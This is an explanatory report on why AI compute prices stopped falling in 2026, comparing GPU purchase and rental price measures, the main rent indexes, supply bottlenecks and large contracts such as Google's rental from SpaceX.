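# When AI chip prices fail to fall: how to judge the effects of scarce supply, vendor pricing, state allocation and purchase limits

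## What AI compute costs and why its price was expected to fall

AI compute is the computing work that specialised chips do to train and run AI models. Companies that develop AI get it by buying chips, renting them by the hour, or paying another firm for each piece of text that its model produces. Compute is usually their largest expense. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

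On average, a dollar has bought more computing every year since the 1940s, and most plans for AI assume that this will continue. But in 2026 rental prices for AI chips rose, even for the six-year-old A100, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes. Whether the old trend has paused or ended depends partly on which of the several prices of AI compute one looks at, and partly on how good the evidence for the trend was.

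### The companies that make and sell AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running a model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from chips for drawing images on a screen. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

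Almost all of these companies send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which prints the circuits onto silicon. To print the finest features, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits next to the processor and is the most expensive part of the chip. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

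Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI thought memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the plants that would relieve it are still several years from opening. Huawei's Ascend chips, about 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate supply chain because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC.

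By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for half of them and more than 66% of their computing capacity. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's share at over 90%, but that is its share of data-centre GPU sales, which exclude Google's and Amazon's chips.

More companies stand between the chip and its user. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro typically put eight GPUs in a box with ordinary processors and network equipment. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, use some of their servers themselves and rent out the rest. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from both kinds of cloud and sell access to their models.

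The same chip can have very different prices at the same time. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for scientists, lists hourly prices for Nvidia's H100 in September 2026. RunPod, a specialist GPU cloud provider, advertised $1.99 to $3.49. Microsoft's Azure charged $6.98, and Amazon charged $6.88 per chip but rented them only in sets of eight.

### Price per chip, per computation, per hour and per token

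The price per chip is what a buyer pays for the hardware. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022. Some sources include the server around the chip in this price, and others don't. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $75,000 by dividing a $600,000 quote for a complete eight-GPU system by eight, while *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses $40,000. Comparing a card price from one source with a server price from another can therefore show a price rise that never happened.

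The price per unit of computation is a chip's price divided by the number of operations it can do each second. Its inverse, price-performance, is the amount of computation a dollar buys. The H100 cost six times as much as the P100, but Epoch AI calculates that it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Together, these figures imply that the H100 is about a hundred times as fast.

How far the price of computing fell between the P100 and the H100 depends on the number format. A chip can write a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The P100 does about 19 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The H100 does about 990 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, so the hundredfold gain in speed compares the H100 at 8 bits with the P100 at 16. With both chips at 16 bits, the price of a trillion operations per second fell from $300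 to about $34, a factor of nearly nine. The seventeenfold gain applies to developers whose models work as well with 8-bit numbers, and the smaller figure applies to others.

The price per GPU-hour, or rental price, is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. Most market reports quote this price, but it doesn't account for how much computation the chip does in that hour. A B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 2.27 times as many as an H100. If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, a B200 therefore costs less per operation at any rent below about $5.45 an hour.

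Users of AI models mostly see a price per token, which is a word or a fragment of one. This price depends on the chip's rent and how fast the chip produces text. A GPU that rents for $2.40 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second makes 7.2 million tokens an hour, at 33 cents per million. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that publishes compute prices, gives a range of 12 to 35 cents per million tokens for models that anyone can download and run on rented, fully busy hardware. S&P Global Energy announced in December 2026 that the price service Platts now quotes compute both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

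The rent and the price per token can move in opposite directions. If better software doubles the number of tokens per second and the rent stays the same, the price per token halves. Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Claims that AI gets ten times cheaper each year are often about the price of tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the cost of running standard tests on AI models, not the cost of compute, between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, and smaller shares to hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold a year because those models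 were larger and used more tokens per question.

### How fast computation has become cheaper

The usual estimate is that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years over the long run. It comes from an Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, which found a doubling time of 2.46 years in 32-bit arithmetic (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). This agreed with the 2.5 years that Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI progress, and roughly with the record of ordinary processors, whose performance per dollar has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940.

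When computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by 32% a year (2^(1/2.5) = 1.32), and the price of a fixed amount of computation falls by 24% a year (1/1.32 = 0.76). Epoch AI reports that leading chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, which means the price of the same computation falls by 23% a year, not 30%.

Other estimates are faster, and one is far slower. The table converts each into both forms.

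| Estimate | Chips and measure | Gain per dollar each year | Fall in price each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 25% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 31% | 24% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 43% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same GPUs, lowest precision each supports | 69% | 41% |
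| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | 49% | 33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, memory bandwidth | 8% | 7% |

Number formats explain much of the gap between 24% and 30%. For the same set of Nvidia chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues find a 24% fall at 32 bits and a 29% fall at 16 bits. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and at first did so in 16 bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit performance to keep old and new chips comparable, so it misses the gain from the faster formats.

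The choice of chips also matters. Epoch AI's later estimates cover about 170 devices from several makers and treat tensor cores separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues include only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which they say most firms use for AI, and pool the two kinds of core because more of one leaves less room on the chip for the other. Zheng and colleagues used Epoch AI's database and still found a 30% fall, so the counting method seems to matter more than the underlying records.

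Their result also depends on which chip the series starts with. Zheng and colleagues cite a fall from $92 per trillion operations per second for the V100 to $16 for the B200, which is only about 22% a year between 2017 and 2024. Starting one year earlier, with the P100 at $300, gives about 31%. A good part of the faster decline therefore comes from the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

Release prices are the weakest part of all these estimates. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find reliable prices for about a third of their GPUs and left those out of the per-dollar analysis. They also did not adjust prices for inflation. Epoch AI's series for leading chips does, and it calculates the price per GPU by dividing the cost of a whole eight-GPU server by eight.

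It seems reasonable to treat 24% and 30% as a range. After five years, computation that initially cost a dollar costs 25 cents at the slower rate and 17 cents at the faster one.

There are two reasons to doubt that the price of compute will fall as fast in the next decade as in the last. First, part of the past fall came from shortening number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further. Second, memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per dollar, the speed at which a chip can fetch data for each dollar of its price, rose only about 8% a year. For work limited by memory speed, including much of text generation, the long-run fall in price has been closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

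The trend is also uneven. Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of the chips customers bought each quarter grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A flat year is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended.

### Why cheaper new chips should lower the rent of old ones

All of these estimates concern the purchase price of new chips. Applying them to rents requires a further argument, that customers won't pay more for an old chip than the same work costs on a new one. According to Epoch AI, by late 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at $26,000. Buyers who could get as many GB300s as they wanted would have had no reason to pay more than about $11,000 for an H100, and less after counting its higher electricity use for the same work. Accountants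 use the same reasoning when they depreciate a GPU to zero over about six years.

Rents fell until late 2025, as this argument predicts. The average H100 rent dropped from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Some of that fall probably came from the end of the 2023 shortage, when the H100 was new and hard to get, rather than from better technology.

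The argument holds only if buyers can get the new chip. If they cannot, the GB300's price no longer limits the H100's rent, which then depends on how much the next customer in the queue will pay.

### Supply, demand and the cost floor

In a monthly supply and demand diagram for existing chips, the horizontal axis shows GPU-hours and the vertical axis shows the rent per hour. The demand curve slopes down because only the most valuable work is worth running at a high rent, and more work becomes worthwhile as the rent falls. The supply curve is low and nearly flat until every chip is busy, because owners will accept any rent that covers their running costs. It then turns straight up, because a higher rent can't add chips within the month. The market-clearing price is the rent at which the two curves cross.

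The cost floor is the lowest rent at which suppliers will keep supplying. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) gives an example in which an eight-GPU server costs $285,000, and networking and storage add 18%. Paying off the total over five years at 9.33% interest takes about $87,000 a year, operations about $12,000, and data centre space about $20,000. That comes to $1.70 per GPU for every hour of the year. If customers use the chips only 70% of the time, each busy hour must bring in about $2.40, compared with $1.90 at 90% use and $3.40 at 50%. These figures exclude electricity.

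That floor applies to someone deciding whether to buy a new server. An existing owner can ignore the purchase price and will keep renting the server out as long as the rent covers operations, space and power, which on the same assumptions come to less than a dollar per busy hour. In a glut, rents can therefore fall well below the cost of new chips. The floor for new servers also includes Nvidia's markup over its own costs, so compute could be cheaper even if the cloud company makes little or no profit.

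Scarcity rent is the part of a price above cost that exists because supply cannot expand fast enough. If the full cost is $2.40 and the market rental price is $3.50, the scarcity rent is $1.10. In a normal market, scarcity rent attracts new supply and disappears as that supply arrives.

The rental price of a chip matters even to companies that never rent one out. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats it as the value of the last GPU-hour that an owner uses, because a hyperscaler should run its own project only if the project is worth more than the rent it gives up. The paper uses a spot price, the rent for immediate short use, of $2.40 for the H100. This equals the cost estimate above, which would suggest that there is no scarcity rent, but the range around that estimate is too wide to tell.

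In a shortage, the rent rises more when customers are less willing to cut back. The price elasticity of demand measures this willingness as the percentage fall in the quantity demanded when the price rises by one percent. Suppose that every chip is busy, that customers would want twice as many GPU-hours as last year at last year's rent, and that supply has grown by 60%. Demand has then outgrown supply by a factor of 2/1.6, or 1.25. With a constant elasticity e, the rent rises by a factor of 1.25 to the power of 1/e, which is an increase of 25% if e is 1, 56% if e is 0.5, and 12% if e is 2.

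*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) describes a small-scale jump in demand. Pearl, a blockchain project that rewards people for GPU work, drew miners to vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs. The share of cheap GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median price rose about 38%. Data-centre GPUs, which few miners wanted, rose about 15% in the same period, so the paper attributes the remaining 23 points to Pearl. It also interprets the figures as an elasticity close to one. Because demand itself moved, the figures trace the supply curve as it climbs towards the point where every machine is busy, and do not give the elasticity of demand.

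### Four ways the trend could break

In this diagram the price of compute falls as long as better chips lower the cost floor and enough of them arrive to bring the rent down to it. Four mechanisms could prevent that:

- Demand could grow faster than the supply chain can add chips, which Fortune (2026) gives as the primary reason that chip costs are rising.
- A dominant vendor, most obviously Nvidia, could raise its prices as fast as its chips improve and so keep the gain that buyers expected.
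- A government could order manufacturers to fill certain orders first, decide who gets how many chips, or seize them, which would leave fewer for everyone else.
- A government could cap what large buyers or whole countries may purchase, as the United States has done with China since 2022, which would raise the cost of compute for those buyers but might lower it for others.

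## Choosing and reading a measure of the compute price

Identifying which of these mechanisms is at work requires knowing how the price moved, and the published figures for early 2026 disagree. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) cites a survey in which the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by about a third between January and March. SemiAnalysis' composite index of H100 rents stayed at about $2.80 an hour in those months. Ornn's index of short-term rents fell at one point to about 23% below its January level, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). All three can be right, because they cover different kinds of rental.

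### Steps in choosing a measure

Which chip's price to track depends on the workload. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest language models run best on Nvidia's newest GB300 systems, while an H100 can still give the best value for training. A forecast of general compute costs should follow at least two chips, because the prices of even similar chips, such as the H100 and H200, moved far apart in 2026.

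Rental terms, including contract length, affect both the price and what the customer gets. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop when they like. Interruptible rentals cost less, but the provider can take the machine back. Contract customers pay for every hour of the term, whether or not they use it, so comparing contract and on-demand prices requires an assumption about how much the customer will use the chip. In October 2025, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for an H100 was $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.60 on demand. At those prices, the contract was cheaper only for customers who used the chip more than about 65% of the time.

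AI labs dominate contracts of four to five years, often for 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, while smaller labs and companies that build products on AI mostly sign for one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because it reflects the last customers to find capacity and the large buyers who spill over from longer contracts. The price of long contracts is the right measure for forecasting a leading lab's costs, and the on-demand or one-year price is the right one for a university's budget.

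The price of compute can depend more on the kind of seller than on the chip. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for each B200 on interruptible terms. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reports that the same chip was $2.31 an hour on Ornn's index in early March. Tunguz also found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers more than doubled between September 2025 and April 2026.

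Transaction prices are better evidence than posted prices, which may be prices that nobody pays. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the two for mid-October 2026. An index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised H100 rates was $3.53, 29% higher.

Posted on-demand prices are also slow to show a shortage. Providers usually leave them unchanged for months, until too many machines stand idle or every machine stays full. The neocloud Nebius, for example, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 in a single step on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Between changes, the share of machines in use is a better signal. SemiAnalysis's on-demand range for the H100 was $2.20 to $3.00 in every month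 from October 2025 to January 2026, but in February providers had nothing left to rent, and customers who already held machines refused to give them up.

Prices also need adjusting for performance. Clusters of identical chips can do different amounts of work depending on their networking and configuration, as The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* explains.

Finally, a comparison between chips needs prices from the same date. Ornn's B200 price rose 114% in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, so a B200 price from March and an H100 price from May can't show which chip was the better buy. Similarly, a comparison over time needs an average that covers the same chips at each date. Sarı reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median posted price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in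 November 2026. That group includes the B200, which according to Tunguz reached the rental market in September 2025, so much of the rise probably comes from faster chips joining the group.

### How the main indexes work

Most GPU rental takes place under private contracts of at least six months, whose prices rarely appear in any public database. SemiAnalysis tries to measure these prices with its one-year H100 index. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The single figure it quotes is the midpoint of that range, which was $1.70 for October 2025 ($1.45 to $1.95) and $2.35 for March 2026 ($2.00 to $2.70). It checks the answers against transaction records and a few deals that it arranges itself.

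The range for March is 70 cents wide, slightly more than the rise since October, so one customer's quote is weak evidence about the trend. But both ends of the range moved up, so the rise is fairly certain. The quoted prices are for customers who pay 25% in advance. If that payment covers the last quarter of the year and the customer's cost of capital is 10% a year, paying in advance adds about 2%, or five cents an hour, to the effective price.

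SemiAnalysis computes its composite index every hour from the prices of hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, weighting hyperscalers most heavily. For the H100, it also gradually phases in each new result from the contract survey. It rejects implausibly large price jumps, and if a source goes missing, it reuses the last price for a limited time. These rules keep out bad data, but they probably also make the index slower to reflect real market jumps. Hyperscalers' list prices change slowly too. This may be why the composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026 while one-year contracts rose 38%.

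Ornn's index tracks short-term prices and uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. It therefore excludes prices that nobody pays, but it also leaves out the long contracts that make up most of the market. In a shortage, the few remaining trades may also come from an unusual set of sellers, so the index can swing more than a typical customer's compute costs.

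Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms, which it adjusts for differences between H100 configurations. *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI* describes the index as a daily average of spot prices from more than 30 sources. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the number of sources had grown to about 100 by November 2026. Wider coverage is an advantage, but adding sources can change the average even when no provider changes its price.

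The two companies' indexes differ in level as well as in movement. Silicon Data's B200 price was just under $5 in January 2026 (iXBT, *Какая амортизация GPU?*, 2026), while Ornn's was less than half that in early March. Comparing an earlier price from one index with a later price from the other could therefore produce a misleading trend.

Two other measures cover only short-term rentals. The Platts assessments from S&P Global Energy give daily US prices for on-demand and interruptible rentals of the H100, H200, B200 and B300. The index company CF Benchmarks collects posted on-demand H100 prices directly from providers' and marketplaces' systems. Its figure is therefore easy to reproduce but has the weaknesses of posted prices.

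Most of these companies also have commercial interests in the market. Ornn helps find buyers for GPU capacity, and SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals. Silicon Data does not broker capacity, but The Next Web points out that investors in the index companies hold stakes elsewhere in the compute market. There is no evidence that these interests have distorted the figures, but the interests are a good reason to check one index against another.

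Futures prices may eventually show what traders expect chip rents to be months ahead. The exchange group CME plans contracts that settle on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes, and its rival ICE plans contracts on Ornn's. Newcomer reported that regulators had approved neither exchange's contracts by November 2026.

### The record from 2023 to late 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest public record of H100 rents. The table gives its figures in dollars per GPU-hour.

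| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | no figure | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | no figure | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
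| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | sold out | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | no figure |

The height of the 2023 peak depends on the customer. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes start-ups paying rents that rose from about $4.70 an hour to more than $8 as they rushed to train a model before their next funding round. Customers with one-year contracts paid about $3. As supply caught up with demand, the composite fell 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025, while the middle of the one-year range fell 43%.

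H100 rents on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.40 in April, reversing a little over half of the fall since late 2023. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as the faster Blackwell chips arrived. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In another post, Tunguz (2026) reported that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

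In early 2026, one-year H100 contract prices began rising about three months before Ornn's index of short-term H100 prices. Tunguz argues the reverse, that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. Ornn's H100 price dipped in the first quarter and began to climb only in early May. It reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) puts Ornn's H200 price at $3.47 to $3.78 in mid-June.

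Rents kept rising through the summer. Silicon Data's H100 price rose from just under $2 in January to close to $3 by August, and its B200 price rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In October, reports of Ornn's data showed that rents for the A100, H100, H200 and B200 were higher than in January.

SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% from October to November, the first monthly fall for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now*. Elon Musk replied that prices at SpaceX, which rents out large clusters, were rising for large, well-networked blocks of GPUs and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. Investing.com's *Musk* adds that SemiAnalysis did not attribute the fall to weaker demand. One month of data cannot show whether the shortage is easing, especially when it covers only the newest chips.

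### Why two reports of Ornn's data disagree

In October 2026, two news reports cited the same analysis of Ornn's data, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but gave different price rises for the same chips.

| Chip | Rise since January in Asianet Newsable | Rise since January in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
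| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | a rise, no figure | 9% |

iXBT most likely mislabelled a different measure. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents for every chip were between 9% and 143% higher than straight-line depreciation would imply, and 9% and 143% are the lowest and highest figures in iXBT's column.

Straight-line depreciation assumes that a chip loses the same amount of value each year until it is worth nothing, in this case after six years. A chip that rented for $3.00 when new should rent for $2.00 after two years. If it rents for $2.40, its rent is 20% above the depreciation line, even though it has fallen by 20%. The gap above the line therefore doesn't measure a rise in the rent.

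There is some doubt about these figures. If the depreciation line started from each chip's January rent, it would have fallen about 13% by October, and every chip's gap above the line would be larger than its rise. The gap is larger for the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000, but not for the H200 or the B200. The line may start from an earlier rent, or the two reports may use prices from different days. Until someone compares the reports with Ornn's daily prices, it seems reasonable to use Asianet Newsable's figures, which separate the two measures, and to treat the H100's rise as between 35% and 54%. The A100's rent rose by an unknown amount. The H200's rent rose much more than the H100's in both sets of figures.

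Newcomer also reports that an Andreessen Horowitz fund led Ornn's first large funding round in June 2026, which is a reason for some care with the source itself.

### Converting rents to dollars per H100-equivalent hour

Dividing a chip's hourly rent by its speed relative to an H100 gives the price of an H100-equivalent hour. For the B200 at 16 bits, that relative speed is 2,250/989, or 2.275. In August 2026, Silicon Data's B200 price was $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, or $2.42 to $2.55 per H100-equivalent hour, against close to $3 for an actual H100. Computation was therefore cheaper on the B200, although its hourly rent was almost twice as high.

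Other sources give very different results for the same calculation.

| Source and date | H100 rent | B200 rent | B200 rent per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, January 2026 | just under $2 | just under $5 | about $2.20 |
| SemiAnalysis composite, spring 2026 | $2.82 | $3.68 | $1.62 |
| Silicon Data, August 2026 | close to $3 | $5.50–5.80 | $2.42–2.55 |
| Nebius list price, until October 2026 | $3.85 | $7.15 | $3.14 |
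| Nebius list price, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $8.50 | $3.74 |

On Silicon Data's figures, the B200 was slightly more expensive per operation than the H100 in January and clearly cheaper in August. H100 rents rose by about 50% in that time and B200 rents by 10% to 16%. Rent per operation therefore rose by at most about a sixth for customers who could get B200s, and by about half for those who stayed with H100s.

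On the SemiAnalysis composite, computation cost 43% less on the B200 than on the H100. But SemiAnalysis reported in March that B200s were almost impossible to find for any rental term, so their lower price could not lower the H100's rent.

Arithmetic speed is only one part of what customers pay for. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so this method counts the two chips as equal. Yet on Asianet Newsable's figures, the H200's rent nearly doubled relative to the H100's between January and October 2026, evidently because customers wanted the memory. For work that involves large models or long texts, memory capacity or bandwidth per dollar may be a better measure. The best measure is the measured cost of doing the actual job on each chip.

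### What Google agreed to pay SpaceX

In June 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from it for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. An average month has 730 hours, so this is about 80.3 million GPU-hours a month at $11.46 each. Some reports round the payment to $900 million, which gives $11.21.

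These prices are about double the short-term index prices for the B200, which were $4.95 on Ornn in late April and $5.50 to $5.80 on Silicon Data in August. A forecaster who used Ornn's price would have budgeted about $400 million a month for the same number of chips. The comparison assumes that Google's chips are Blackwells. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) supports this by listing Google among the clients that had received SpaceX's bulk Blackwell rates.

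Several features of the contract could justify a higher price. It covers ordinary processors and memory as well as GPUs. It supplies a very large number of chips at once, when providers had few to offer. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for its Gemini Enterprise product, which suggests that it was paying partly to get capacity quickly.

Google can also leave the contract long before its full term ends. *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (Moon, 2026) values it at $30 billion, the total of all the monthly payments. But either side can end it with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 (Shah, 2026, *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware*). If Google gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay for about six months, or $5.5 billion. A customer who can leave this early should expect to pay more per hour than one who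 commits to five years.

SpaceX's other prices suggest that size alone does not explain the gap. According to Sen, smaller customers paid $15.00 to $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell GPU, more than Google, until SpaceX cut the rate to $10–12 late in 2026. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, and Shah estimates that Google's deal covers about half as much capacity. If that means Anthropic has about 220,000 GPUs, it pays about $7.80 an hour for each. The rate may be lower because some of the GPUs are older.

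Large contracts can also be cheaper than spot. Sen reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which then offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027. Ornn's transaction price for the H200 was $6.53. The offer seems inconsistent with a general premium for large blocks, although older chips and later delivery may explain some of the discount.

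A forecast of what a leading AI developer will pay should therefore start from recent large contracts rather than a spot index, with a wide range around them. Each contract is a single negotiation, so the Google price isn't the market price for everyone else.

### Common errors in reading compute prices

A chip's purchase price is a poor guide to the price of compute. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. Over roughly the same period, the midpoint of the price range for one-year rental contracts fell 43%. Spread over five years at 70% use, a $26,000 purchase price is about 85 cents per hour of use. That figure is the same whether the owner rented out the chip for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 or $2.35 in March 2026.

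Comparing prices for different contract lengths can show a rise or a fall that no customer experienced. Ornn's record short-term price of $2.94 in May 2026 was 73% above the one-year price of $1.70 in October 2025, but the one-year price itself had risen only 41%, to $2.40, by April. The same error can hide the recovery in prices. That $2.40 is 70% below the $8 that some start-ups paid in 2023, but only about 19% below the one-year price in late 2023.

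Rents alone also can't show why they rose. Tunguz links jumps in B200 prices to the release of new AI models, but labs release models so often that some releases would coincide with jumps by chance. SemiAnalysis stresses demand from AI agents, and also reports that higher server prices led some operators to delay new clusters, which reduced supply. Growing demand and shrinking supply both raise rents, but the number of GPU-hours that customers rent can help to separate them. If rents and hours rise together, demand has probably grown faster than supply. If rents rise while hours fall, supply has probably shrunk, or someone is holding it back. When every chip is already in use, hours can grow only as fast as new chips arrive, so the growth in chip supply also needs to be measured.

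## Estimating how fast chip supply can grow

The output of AI chips grows only as fast as the slowest step in the supply chain. An estimate of next year's supply should therefore be the smallest of the chip counts that the available wafers, memory, packaging and data centres each allow. Past sales provide a check on the result.

### What the sales data show

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates quarterly sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from financial reports, company statements and analysts' figures. It measures sales in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit speed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year (2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5). In 2023, when the H100 was new, it grew about sixfold.

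Rents depend on all the chips in service, both old and new. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. It assumed that a chip starts work one quarter after its sale and counted 16 million as running, which implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept doubling every nine months, they would add up to about 29 million in 2026 and bring cumulative sales to 49 million, 2.5 times the level a year earlier. That is close to the 2.6-fold growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

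For most chips, the 90% confidence interval in Epoch AI's data spans a factor of about two. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia figures most and its Amazon figures least. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

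### Advanced wafers

In 2026 the main AI chip families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, are moving to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, puts N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, including the ordinary processors and network chips that work alongside AI chips. Most of the rest goes to smartphones and PCs.

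Wafer counts can be converted into data centre capacity. Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. He gave the estimate in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. TechNode's range comes to 1.9 to 2.1 million wafers a year, and 60% of that would supply 21 to 23 gigawatts. Patel put the world's actual additions at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because many of the chips sold in 2026 are still Blackwells, which TSMC makes on an older process.

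TSMC cannot add much N3 capacity quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. A new chip plant takes two to three years to build. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and move some production steps to other plants, but still fall short of demand for two years.

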